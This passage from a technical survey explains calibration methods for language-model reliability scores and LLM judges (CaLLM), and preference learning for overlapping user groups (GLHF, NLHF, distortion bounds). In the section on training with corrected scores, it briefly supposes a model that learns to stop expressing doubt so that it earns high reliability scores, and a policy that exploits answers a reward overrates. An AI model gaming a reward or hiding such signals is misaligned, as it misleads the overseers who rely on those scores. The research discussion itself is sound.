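Having a 31-billion-parameter model read every answer's reasoning takes a lot of compute. The researchers also tried groups based only on the length of the reasoning and on how often it contained phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Adding these to the topic groups gave about three fifths of the improvement on three benchmarks, but only a fifth on PopQA.

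### When extra groups do not help

Adding groups doesn't always improve the scores. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of answer. They are correct 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and their scores start at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two kinds, the algorithm corrects both scores and leaves the third at 0.2.

Suppose the developer adds a group that contains all the answers. The largest available correction raises both scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the average rate for those two kinds. All three kinds now have the same score, so their errors partly cancel. The remaining errors are within the example's loose tolerance, so the algorithm stops. The final scores' average squared distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with about 0.05 without the extra group.

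The researchers also tried to predict whether people would label a response unsafe. Adding the ten reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the squared error only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety reasoning lowered it to 0.102, but the worst topic's calibration error was then 0.106, compared with 0.068 for topic groups alone.

Corrections can also fail on new kinds of question. The researchers corrected scores on one benchmark and tested them on another, in all twelve combinations. Using topic and reasoning groups together always did better than using topic groups alone, and reasoning groups alone did better still in eleven of the twelve. But corrections learned on PopQA, where the model is usually wrong, made scores too low on MMLU, where it is usually right. Correcting with topic groups alone raised the squared error on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.432, while correcting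 with reasoning groups alone raised it to 0.240.

### Turning a judge's biases into groups

Developers often use a language model as a judge because collecting human opinions on every pair of answers is slow and expensive. The judge takes a prompt with two answers and outputs its confidence that a person would prefer the one shown first. Earlier research found that judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) treats each of these biases as a calibration error within a group of comparisons.

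The length groups depend on whether the first answer is longer than the second, shorter or the same length. The model-family groups depend on whether the first answer, the second, both or neither came from the judge's own family. Position is harder to group by, because every comparison has a first and a second answer. The researchers put each pair in alphabetical order by the names of the models that wrote the answers, then group the comparisons by whether the judge saw the pair in that order or reversed.

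Write f for the judge's score and let Y be 1 if the person chose the first answer and 0 otherwise. The bias on a group is the largest value, over bands of scores such as 0.6 to 0.7, of

|average of (Y − f) among the group's comparisons in that band|.

This definition takes people's choices as the standard, so a judge that shares people's bias towards longer answers counts as unbiased. It also doesn't show whether length causes the judge's errors or is only correlated with them.

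The correction method, CaLLM, uses MCGrad to adjust the scores. MCGrad's trees take as input the original score and a representation of the two answers, made by subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's and compressing the result to between 4 and 32 numbers. Nobody has to label which comparisons involve a longer answer or the judge's own model family. However, the trees can correct a bias related to length or family only if the compressed numbers contain enough information about it.

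### What the representation has to contain

The paper proves a bound on the bias that remains. For one group and one band of scores, it has the form

remaining bias ≤ [ατ + P × (λφ + ψχ)] / Q.

P is the share of all comparisons that fall in the band, and Q is the share that fall in both the band and the group. The proof also uses a stand-in for the group, which is a function of the representation that the correction method can use.

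| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| ατ | The calibration error that the correction leaves on the stand-in |
| λ | The part of the judge's error that the representation does not reveal |
| φ | The part of group membership that the representation does not reveal |
| ψ | How far the stand-in is from the best estimate of membership that the representation allows |
| χ | A limit on the error that the representation reveals but the correction has not removed |

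Suppose the first answer is longer in half of all comparisons. People prefer it 60% of the time in those cases and 40% of the time otherwise, but the judge always gives a score of 0.5, so it is calibrated overall. If the representation contains no information about length, the trees cannot separate the two kinds of comparison. In that case λ is 0.1, φ is 0.5 and the other terms are zero. The bound is then 0.1 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.1, which equals the judge's error on the group.

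The product of λ and φ is zero if either factor is zero. If the representation shows which answer is longer, φ is zero, and the trees can correct the two kinds of comparison separately. If the representation shows the judge's error, λ is zero, and the trees can remove the error without identifying the group. For example, if every score is 0.1 too low, raising them all by 0.1 also corrects the scores of long answers. An unnamed group is therefore protected only if the representation captures either the group or the judge's error on it. The correction method must also be able to use that information, which ψ and χ measure.

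A developer who already suspects a particular bias can add a feature that is 1 for members of the affected group and 0 for everyone else. The representation then determines membership exactly, so φ is zero. The group can serve as its own stand-in, so ψ is zero too. Only the term ατ/Q remains, and the developer can reduce it with a more accurate correction. But dividing by Q still makes the guarantee weak for rare groups.

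The bound shows when protection is possible, but it can't certify a particular judge. λ depends on the true probability that people prefer each answer, which nobody observes. The theorem also assumes that the correction has achieved multicalibration over functions of the representation, which MCGrad does not guarantee.

### How well the correction worked

The researchers used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. They tested it on five datasets:

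- PKU, with 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts, labelled by which answer was more helpful;
- Arena, with 53,800 votes by users on answers to their own prompts;
- PPE, with 10,200 similar votes;
- RewardBench, with about 3,000 comparisons, labelled by manually checked correctness instead of votes;
- MT-Bench, with 709 comparisons judged by human experts.

They tested the correction on each dataset with five-fold cross-validation, keeping all comparisons for the same prompt in the same fold.

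They compared CaLLM with four methods designed for particular biases. The simplest runs the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and averages the scores. Another estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had the same length. They also tried methods such as Platt scaling, which, like CaLLM, learn from people's choices. The table gives some of the errors. Each is based on the largest gap between scores and people's choices, over any range of scores, in the worst group.

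| Dataset and bias | Original judge | Best bias-specific method | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, position | 12.3% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| PKU, length | 22.5% | 19.3% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| Arena, position | 16.1% | 8.2% | 5.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Arena, length | 16.2% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Arena, family | 16.1% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
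| RewardBench, position | 7.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench, length | 16.2% | 14.6% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 12.3% |

CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias, before the researchers named any groups. The comparison with Platt scaling is more informative than the comparison with the bias-specific methods, because most of those don't learn from people's choices. Platt scaling achieved most of CaLLM's improvement for position and family bias on Arena, but less than a quarter of it for length bias on PKU.

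Cancelling errors probably explain this difference. A judge that favours longer answers gives scores that are too high when the first answer is longer and too low when it is shorter. One curve applied to all the scores can't correct both errors. A judge that favours the first answer gives scores that are too high in both position groups, so lowering all the scores helps.

The results for named groups mostly fit the theory. Trees identified the family groups from the representation with about 98% accuracy, and naming those groups changed little. The trees identified the length groups with about 92% accuracy, and naming those halved the error on PKU. Also on PKU, the trees identified the position groups no better than chance, yet CaLLM still cut the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%. This can happen when the representation reveals the judge's error but not the group.

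With a different judge or embedding model, naming the groups usually helped, but a few errors rose slightly, possibly by chance. The proof assumes unlimited data, and in a small sample an extra feature also gives the trees another way to fit noise. MT-Bench was too small to show much. Even the original judge had no clear bias on it by the paper's strict statistical test.

The researchers also generated 1,000 groups from the embeddings of the prompts and answers, to test for biases that nobody had named. CaLLM reduced the worst error across these groups by a median of about 52%, compared with 25% for the best bias-specific method. This test favours CaLLM, because its representation comes from the same answer embeddings. The test also does not cover biases that the embeddings fail to capture, for which the theory offers no guarantee.

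The judge's accuracy also rose, by 4.6 percentage points on average. On PKU, for example, its agreement with people's choices rose from 63% to 69%. Accuracy rose partly because the corrected scores were better calibrated. Suppose the correction moves a score from 0.45 to 0.60, which reverses the judge's decision. If the new score is calibrated, the new decision is right 60% of the time, and the old one would have been right 40% of the time. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that accuracy rises whenever such gains exceed the remaining calibration error.

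Part of the gain may come simply from adding a more flexible model, as in Meta's tests on public data. The trees learn from up to tens of thousands of human choices, and the researchers did not compare CaLLM with a preference model trained directly on the same data.

### From corrected scores to trained models

Developers train language models to score well with judges and reward models, so errors in these scores matter for alignment. Some evidence suggests that reward models' errors vary between groups of prompts or answers. *InfAlign* (2024) examined a reward model's scores for 100 answers to each of ten prompts. On most prompts, the scores did not match the answers' ranks, and the size of the mismatch varied between prompts. *CHARM* (2025) found that several reward models valued one language model's answers differently than people did. Training the reward models further on preference data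 adjusted for this difference improved their benchmark results, while training on unadjusted data had little effect.

The two October experiments correct scores but do not train a model on them. A developer could use the corrected scores to warn users about doubtful answers or to compare models more fairly. Fedorova and colleagues deliberately keep their scores out of training, because a model rewarded for high reliability scores could learn to stop expressing doubt in its reasoning instead of making fewer mistakes. The reasoning groups would then no longer help identify which answers to distrust.

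Training also changes the mix of answers being scored. Suppose a reward's errors, weighted by each group's share of the calibration data, are all within 0.01. A kind of answer that makes up 2% of those data could still have scores that are 0.5 too high. If training on the reward raises that share to half of the model's answers, the average score becomes 0.25 too high. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for prompts like those in the calibration data, not for prompts chosen to cause errors. Training can have a similar effect to choosing such prompts, because it steers the model towards answers that the reward overrates.

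Calibration does not always fail in this way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports training Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with a calibrated judge as the reward. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a standard judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never exceeded the share of answers that were correct, so the model did not learn to exploit the judge.

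The better reward only partly led to a better model. The model answered each question eight times, and in 57% of cases the answers were all correct or all wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from comparing them. The calibration figures also cover all the answers together, so a small group of overrated answers could go unnoticed. It remains unclear whether calibration within groups would survive training equally well.

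A reward for correct answers can rely on an answer key, but people's preferences differ, and most of CaLLM's labels combine them. For MT-Bench, the researchers took the majority of the experts' votes on each comparison and discarded ties. A score calibrated to such labels estimates how often a majority prefers the first answer, not what share of people do. If 60% of people prefer it, a majority of five randomly chosen voters will prefer it about 68% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

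The groups in CaLLM also describe answers, not the people who judged them. In the first section's example, whether users preferred long answers depended on the combination of their age and place. If the texts contain no clues about who is asking, a score of 0.4 is calibrated on every group of answers but wrong by 0.2 for every user.

Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's removes much of what the answers have in common, including any hints the prompt gave about the user, such as its language or topic. A developer who had recorded each voter's age and location could define groups by them, just as with length or position, but the corrected judge would then need the same information about every new user.

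## Learning from preferences for overlapping groups of users

A language model often has information about its users, such as their settings or notes saved from past conversations, so it can answer different people differently. Brodkey and colleagues use this information to serve many overlapping groups with one *policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each answer. In their method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), each training user chooses once between two answers. With enough users, the method guarantees every listed group an average benefit within a known factor of the most the group could get if all its members were treated alike. The factor comes from earlier work on how much a choice between two answers can reveal.

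### Choices do not show how much people care

Suppose each person's *utility* from an answer is a number between 0 and 1, and *welfare* is the average utility in a group. A developer who could observe utilities would train the model to maximise welfare, but developers usually see only which answers people chose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much welfare can be lost as a result.

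They assume that people choose according to the *Bradley–Terry model*. If u(a) is a person's utility from answer a, the probability that this person chooses a over b is

σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility. With β = 4, a person picks the better answer 98% of the time if the utilities differ by 1, and 60% of the time if they differ by 0.1. With β = 1, these figures are 73% and 52%.

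If one person made the same choice many times, the developer could work out how strong the preference was. With a single choice from each person, the developer can't tell strong preferences from weak ones. Suppose β is 4, and 17% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B. The other 83% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. The minority nearly always picks A, the majority picks B 60% of the time, and each answer wins half of the comparisons. But A's welfare, meaning its average utility across all users, is 0.17, while B's is 0.083.

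Now suppose there are 100 answers, and all except A are like B. Every pair of answers splits users evenly, so no amount of data can reveal which answer is A. A developer who picks at random gets an average welfare of 0.084, about half of what A would give.

*Distortion* measures this loss as the welfare of the best fixed choice divided by the learned policy's welfare. Lower is better, and here it is about 2.03. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that comparisons alone can't identify the best answer exactly, but that a policy may still get close to the best welfare.

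Ordinary RLHF can do worse than random guessing does here. Its reward model also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as if they all came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers. With β = 4, it could look like this:

| Answer | Utility for 94% of users | Utility for 6% of users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.235 |
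| B | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data involve C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does (7.6% of the time against 7.5%). The reward model then gives B a higher score than A. Suppose also that the language model almost never produces C, and the penalty for changing its behaviour keeps C rare. Training then favours B over A, even though B has about a quarter of A's welfare. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

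Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the model gives before training. Without that mismatch, RLHF with a limit on extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion, so disagreement among users does not usually make RLHF fail by itself.

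### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, NLHF, that compares answers in pairs instead of scoring each one separately. Developers train a preference model to predict what share of people prefer the first of two answers. They then look for a policy whose answers people prefer, on average, at least half the time over those of any other policy. Such a policy is an equilibrium strategy in a game between two policies.

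The solution is often a *lottery*, which chooses among several answers with fixed probabilities. Suppose 32% of users prefer answer 2 to answer 1, 34% prefer answer 1 to answer 3, and 34% prefer answer 3 to answer 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The answers beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Answer 1 gets a slightly higher reward than the others, so RLHF without a penalty would always give it. NLHF gives answers 1 and 2 with a probability of 34% each and answer 3 with a probability of 32%. Munos and colleagues argue that this lottery better reflects the variety of preferences.

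With unlimited data, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of NLHF is at most

D = (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

and that no method can guarantee less from one comparison per user.

| β | D | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as choices become more reliable because noise in the choices reveals how strong a preference is. An answer's share of wins rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility when β is small, but when β is very large, everyone picks the better answer, whether it is slightly or much better.

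The same bound holds if the policy has to stay close to a reference policy, such as the model before training. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which is zero for identical lotteries, and the developer caps it at τ. For example, if the reference policy gives each of four answers a probability of 25% and τ is 0.5, the new policy cannot give any answer a probability above about 73%.

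Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) gives everyone the same lottery over responses, so its guarantee covers only the population as a whole. A group with unusual tastes could do much worse.

### One specialist for each group

If the groups did not overlap, a developer could run NLHF separately for each one. GLHF handles overlapping groups by adapting the sleeping-experts method. It works with one prompt, m candidate answers and a list of K groups that together include everyone. Each group has a *specialist*, which consists of a lottery and a weight. For each training user, the algorithm does the following:

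1. It takes the specialists for the user's groups and averages their lotteries, giving more influence to those with higher weights and learning rates. The result is the current policy for this user.
2. It draws one answer from this policy and another at random from the remaining answers. The user picks one.
3. It moves each of these specialists' lotteries towards the chosen answer. It also raises the weights of specialists that would have done better than the current policy, and lowers the weights of those that would have done worse.
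4. If a lottery is now further than τ from the reference policy, the algorithm moves it back to the limit.

Suppose a young, urban user has two possible answers, a long one and a short one. The specialist for young users gives the long answer with 50% probability, and the specialist for urban users gives it with 70% probability. They have equal influence, so this user gets the long answer with 60% probability. The user picks the long answer.

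The algorithm gives the chosen answer a score equal to the policy's probability for the rejected answer, and gives the rejected answer a score equal to minus the policy's probability for the chosen one. So the long answer scores 0.4 and the short answer scores −0.6. With more than two answers, the algorithm divides both scores by the two answers' combined probability. The current policy's average score is always zero, here 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The young specialist's lottery averages −0.1 and the urban specialist's 0.1.

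With learning rates of 0.1, the young specialist's weight falls by 1% and the urban specialist's rises by 1%. The probability of the long answer rises from 50% to 52.5% in the young specialist's lottery and from 70% to 72.1% in the urban specialist's. The full algorithm also lowers a group's learning rates as it gets more data about that group.

As with sleeping experts, the model answers a new user by picking a past round at random and using that round's policy. The new user doesn't have to compare anything.

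### From winning comparisons to welfare

GLHF's first guarantee concerns the *margin* of one policy over another, which is the probability that a user prefers the first policy's answer minus the probability that the user prefers the second's. With high probability, no fixed lottery has an average margin of more than ε over GLHF's policy in any listed group, where ε depends on the group's size. This guarantee requires no assumption about how choices relate to utility.

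The step from margins to welfare uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer whose utility is higher by d has a margin of f(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1. This curve has a slope of β/2 at d = 0 and flattens as d grows, so many weak preferences can cancel out a few strong ones. With β = 4, a small advantage in utility gives a margin about twice its size, but the largest possible advantage, 1, gives a margin of only 0.96.

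Now suppose a member of the group gets a utility of u from the policy's answer and v from the answer of the group's best fixed lottery. Gölz and colleagues show that

f(u − v) ≤ (β/2)u − f(1)v.

If u is larger, the margin is at most the starting slope, β/2, times the advantage. If v is larger, the policy's answer loses by at least f(1) times the difference, because the curve lies above the line joining its values at 0 and 1. The inequality covers both cases because f(1) is at most β/2.

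The comparison guarantee implies that the average of the left side over the group is at least −ε. Let W be the group's welfare under GLHF and W\* its welfare under its best fixed lottery. Averaging both sides and rearranging gives

W ≥ W\*/D − 2ε/β.

As the number of users grows, ε shrinks towards zero, and the distortion in every listed group falls to D or less. Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee for each group therefore matches the best possible guarantee for a whole population.

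No method can improve on D for all possible groups, because the features that define the groups may have nothing to do with what people want. In that case, the example with 100 answers applies inside each group, and knowing someone's group does not help find the best answer.

Gölz and colleagues show that the limit remains for a wide range of methods, including RLHF and NLHF, even when each user makes several comparisons and a method could look for patterns in that person's choices. The limit applies to any method that gives an answer a probability of at most 1/m if that answer loses to every other answer head to head.

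### Groups whose members share a favourite

The factor D allows for any amount of disagreement within a group. Brodkey and colleagues prove a second bound that is tighter when members largely agree. Let the *shortfall* be the members' average utility from their own favourite answers, minus the group's welfare under its best fixed lottery. Then

W ≥ W\* − (D − 1) × shortfall − ε/f(1).

Suppose β is 4, and a group's members would get 0.80 on average from their own favourites and 0.75 from the group's best fixed lottery. With enough data, GLHF gives them at least 0.70, so their distortion is at most 1.08 instead of 2.07. If all the members share a favourite and the policy can always give it, the shortfall is zero and the distortion approaches 1.

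The limit on distance from the reference policy can also create a shortfall. Suppose everyone in a group gets a utility of 1 from the same answer and 0 from the other three, but the policy can give that answer at most 73% of the time. The shortfall is then 0.27, and with β = 4 the second bound guarantees only that the distortion is at most 1.68, even though the members agree completely.

The second bound gives developers a reason to look for groups whose members want similar things, because a demographic group with divided tastes still has only the weaker guarantee.

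Good results for every group don't guarantee a good result for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user, who all want answer A. The first group contains kinds 1 and 2, and the second contains kinds 2 and 3. If the policy gives A only to kind 2, half of each group gets it, so each group's distortion is 2. But only a third of the population gets A, so the overall distortion is 3. The developer can prevent this by adding a group that contains everyone.

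### How many users the guarantee needs

For a group that makes up a share p of T training users, the bound on the margin is

ε = 8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp).

R is m − 1 if the algorithm chooses pairs as described above, which is called *active sampling*. If it picks every pair at random, R is m(m − 1)/2, because many comparisons involve only answers that the policy rarely gives. H depends on the number of groups K and on δ, the probability that the guarantee fails:

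H = τ + log(K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))) + log(2K/δ).

(The first logarithm counts as 1 if it is smaller than that.)

With four answers, active sampling, τ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, 100 groups and a million users, H is 15.5. A 5% group has about 50,000 members, so ε is about 0.25. With 10,000 groups, H rises to 24.7 and ε to 0.32, so listing a hundred times as many groups makes the bound only 27% larger. Picking pairs at random instead of using active sampling would raise ε more, from 0.25 to 0.36 with 100 groups.

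A margin of 0.25 is still a weak guarantee, since it allows some fixed lottery to beat the policy by 62.5% to 37.5%. Suppose β is 4 and the group's best fixed lottery gives it a welfare of 0.8. The formula then guarantees the group a welfare of only 0.26, a distortion of about 3.1. Reducing ε to 0.05 for this group would take about 24 million users, all comparing answers to the same question. With β = 1, the factor D is smaller, but the same ε lowers the guaranteed welfare by four times as much.

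### Coffee and blue skies

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on two sets of ratings. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one choice per person. The algorithm received only the choices and group memberships, and the researchers measured welfare using the ratings of people they had left out of training.

The first set comes from a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. Of the 3,744 people who rated all four, the researchers set aside 375 to help choose groups. They chose women, people aged 45 or over, people who rated their own coffee expertise at 1 to 4, people with children, and people who work from home, plus a group for everyone. Among those 375, the first three groups' preferences between coffees were negatively correlated with the population's. The researchers had already explored the data and chose the groups partly for such differences.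 The results therefore show what GLHF can do when groups disagree, but they don't measure how common such disagreement is.

The second set is synthetic. The researchers wrote six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" Four are correct but vary in technical detail and style. Two are wrong, including one that attributes the colour to reflection from the oceans. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 10 on behalf of 16 invented personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The researchers combined these ratings into 1,664 artificial respondents and reserved 167 of them for choosing groups. They started with eight groups, each defined by a single attribute, and used a fixed rule to pick the four whose preferences were least like the population's and a fifth that was more typical. They again added a group containing everyone.

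In the main test, the simulated person always chose the higher-rated option, with ties broken at random. The table gives the average distortion in the worst group.

| Policy | Coffee | Blue sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal probability for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF had lower distortion than NLHF in all six groups in both studies. On coffee, even a policy that learned nothing did better for the worst group than NLHF. NLHF had moved towards the coffees that most people liked and away from those that the dissenting groups preferred. When the researchers let the policies move further from equal probabilities, NLHF served the population better and these groups worse, while GLHF's worst-group distortion kept falling. For coffee drinkers as a whole, GLHF made little difference: their distortion was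 0.992, compared with 1.005 under NLHF. (It can be below 1 because GLHF gives different lotteries to different people, while the benchmark gives everyone the same one.)

The theory does not explain these results. When choices always follow ratings, β is infinite and so is D. There were also too few users. With about 3,000 people in each coffee training set, the bound on the margin exceeds 1, the largest possible margin, for all five subgroups.

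GLHF kept its advantage over NLHF when the researchers added noise to the choices. With β = 4, GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 on coffee and 1.06 on the blue-sky answers, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for NLHF. But with much noisier choices (β of 1 or 0.5) and random pairs, GLHF did slightly worse on coffee than equal probabilities. Active sampling helped a little in the main test. In the blue-sky study, it matched the final result of random pairs with about half as many comparisons.

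The blue-sky study is an easy test, because its groups correspond to instructions given to the rating model. A persona who "enjoys expressive and literary wording" belongs to the expressive group, and some of the answers differ mainly in how expressive they are, so group membership is bound to reveal a lot about preferences. The coffee ratings come from real people, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the answers a language model can write.

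Neither study compares GLHF with another method that uses group membership. The five subgroups in the blue-sky study divide people into only eight combinations, with more than 160 training respondents in each on average, so a developer could have run NLHF separately for each combination. The experiments show that information about groups is useful, but not that GLHF uses it better than simpler methods.

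The welfare figures also depend on the researchers' assumptions that all steps on the rating scale are worth the same amount of utility for everyone, and that the lowest rating means zero utility. The theory has a similar assumption, because it uses the same β for everyone. If some people choose more carelessly than others, their choices look like those of people with weaker preferences, and the policy may give too little weight to what they want.

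### Protecting the worst-off group, or setting a floor

Other researchers have protected groups by changing the training objective. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the highest loss among the groups. It adds the user's group to the prompt and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. The loss is high when training has not raised the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones. Groups that have had higher losses so far get more weight in each update.

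Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a very small model that is long out of date. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the worst group's loss and narrowed the gaps between countries. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance, and offer a version that balances the two.

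Brodkey and colleagues object that a group can be far from its own best result without being the worst-off group. Suppose one group's members split evenly on every pair of answers, so their average log loss can't fall below 0.69. A second group's members agree 95% of the time, so their loss could be as low as 0.20, but it is 0.50. The first group has the higher loss, so lowering the second group's loss would not improve the objective. GLHF avoids this problem by comparing each group with its own benchmark.

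Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, instead set a minimum welfare for a protected group. They fit one reward model to the target population's choices and another to the protected group's choices. They then maximise the population's reward, minus the usual penalty for changing the model's behaviour, while keeping the group's average reward above a floor. The training objective becomes

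population reward + λ × group reward − penalty,

and the algorithm raises λ until the policy reaches the floor. Because the reward models contain estimation errors, a cautious version aims above the floor by the largest likely error. With high probability, the policy it returns really does meet the floor. If the data can't support such a policy, the algorithm reports this instead of returning one.

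Setting the floor is difficult because choices reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to a group's reward for every answer would not change its members' choices but would raise the group's measured welfare by 10. A floor such as 0.6 is therefore meaningless until the developer fixes the zero point in some other way. Latham and Moharrami point out that a developer could avoid this problem by requiring a minimum improvement over the original model. GLHF's welfare bound doesn't need a zero point either, because it holds for any utilities between 0 and 1 that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

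Their experiment used a public dataset with separate labels for which of two answers was safer and which was more helpful, so it did not involve groups of people. They trained a policy to maximise safety while keeping helpfulness above a floor. The starting policy was 0.24 below the floor, and the trained policy was at the floor or very close to it. But the same fitted reward model was used to set the floor and measure the result, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the answers more helpful.

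The method also extends to several floors, with a separate λ for each group. A single policy must be able to meet all the floors at once, which may be impossible if groups have opposite preferences and the policy can't distinguish their members. GLHF's benchmarks never conflict in this way, because some feasible policy always satisfies the comparison guarantee for every group.

Sometimes everyone has to get the same answer, for example when a group uses a model to draft a shared decision. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. In their example, half of the people get utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 from options A, B and C, and the other half get 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair of options splits the population evenly, so pooled comparisons can't show that B is a compromise. If the developer records which half each person belongs to, they can learn each half's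 rewards separately and then choose B, which gives everyone 0.5. A policy that could treat the two halves differently would give A to the first half and C to the second, and everyone would get 1.

### Listing the groups and recognising their members

GLHF protects only the groups that the developer listed in advance. In the first section's example, most young urban and old rural users preferred a long answer, but most members of each single-attribute group (young, old, rural and urban) preferred a short one. Giving everyone the short answer therefore satisfies the comparison guarantee for those four groups. To protect young urban and old rural users, the developer has to list those combinations as well.

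The sample bound would allow a very long list of groups, but GLHF would need too much computation to use one. If the developer listed every group that twenty yes/no attributes define, GLHF would have to update about a million specialists after every comparison. It also has to store the specialists' lotteries and weights from every round, or some way to reconstruct them. Okoroafor's prediction algorithms avoid such lists by calling an ERM oracle, but Brodkey and colleagues do not give a version of GLHF that does this.

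The model also needs data on which groups a user belongs to, both during training and when it answers. In the coffee study, people who did not report their age or gender were not counted in any group defined by those attributes, so they kept the guarantee for the whole population but lost the guarantees for those groups. The same would happen to a user who withholds such details from a language model.

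The theory covers one prompt and a fixed list of answers, but language models receive an endless variety of questions and generate their own answers. No developer could collect millions of comparisons for each question. A practical version would have to predict preferences on new questions from choices on similar ones, and the bounds do not cover errors in those predictions. Longer lists of answers also require more data; with active sampling, the number of users needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of answers.

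Finally, GLHF gives groups more of the answers their members prefer, whether or not those answers are true. Few of the synthetic respondents liked the wrong explanations of the blue sky best. If most members of some group had preferred the one about the oceans, GLHF would have learned to give them that explanation more often.

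## Representing disagreement among users without group labels

GLHF protects only groups that a developer has listed and can recognise. Many preference datasets contain no information about the people who voted, but some show how the votes on each pair of answers split. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses those splits to train several reward functions that disagree with one another roughly as often as people do.

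### Matching the annotators' votes

Each reward function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a prompt and two possible answers, let p\* be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer, and let p̂ be the total weight of the functions that rank it higher. The set of functions, called an *ensemble*, is *pairwise calibrated* to within ε if

E[(p̂ − p\*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average covers prompts and pairs of answers that the language model gives before this training. Only the order in which a function ranks the answers counts, not the size of the rewards.

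*Towards Pluralistic Alignment* gives an example with three annotators. Two rank A first, B second and C third, while the other ranks B first, A second and C third.

| Pair | Share of annotators | One function (A, B, C) | Two functions (A, B, C and B, A, C), weighted 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single function is off by 1/3 on the first pair, so its average squared error over the three pairs is 1/27, or about 0.04. The two functions match every share.

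### How many functions it takes

Giving every annotator a separate function would match the share of annotators who prefer each answer in every comparison, but nobody observes the annotators' complete rankings, and a developer could not train thousands of models. Halpern and colleagues prove that about 1/(4ε) functions are enough for an average squared error of ε. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and give each a function that ranks answers as they do. If a share p of all annotators prefers the first of two answers, the squared error of the sample's share is p(1 − p)/k on average, which is at most 1/(4k). This holds for every comparison, so at least one sample has an average squared error across comparisons within this bound. For a typical error of 0.1 (ε = 0.01), 25 functions are enough, however many annotators, prompts and answers there are.

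This proves that a small ensemble exists, but finding a perfect one becomes NP-hard as the number of answers grows, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every share. Part of the difficulty is that some sets of shares are impossible. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200%, but here they add up to 210%. With many answers, such conflicts are much harder to detect. The hardness result leaves open whether a fast method can find nearly calibrated ensembles.

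A calibrated ensemble could also include a function that most people would find extreme. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often a function disagrees with a random annotator, and they prove that a developer can remove the functions that disagree most with a limited loss of calibration. But the bound is weak. Suppose an ensemble is typically off by 0.05, and even the least controversial function disagrees with annotators 20% of the time. Under one setting of the theorem, the developer removes only functions that disagree more than 80% of the time, and the remaining ensemble can be off by as much as 0.55. The measure also doesn't distinguish harmful views from merely rare ones.

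Their bound on the amount of data is similarly loose. With four reward functions, each a weighted sum of 1,000 features, the bound is uninformative for fewer than about 700,000 comparisons, which is more than any of their datasets contains.

### What the experiments found

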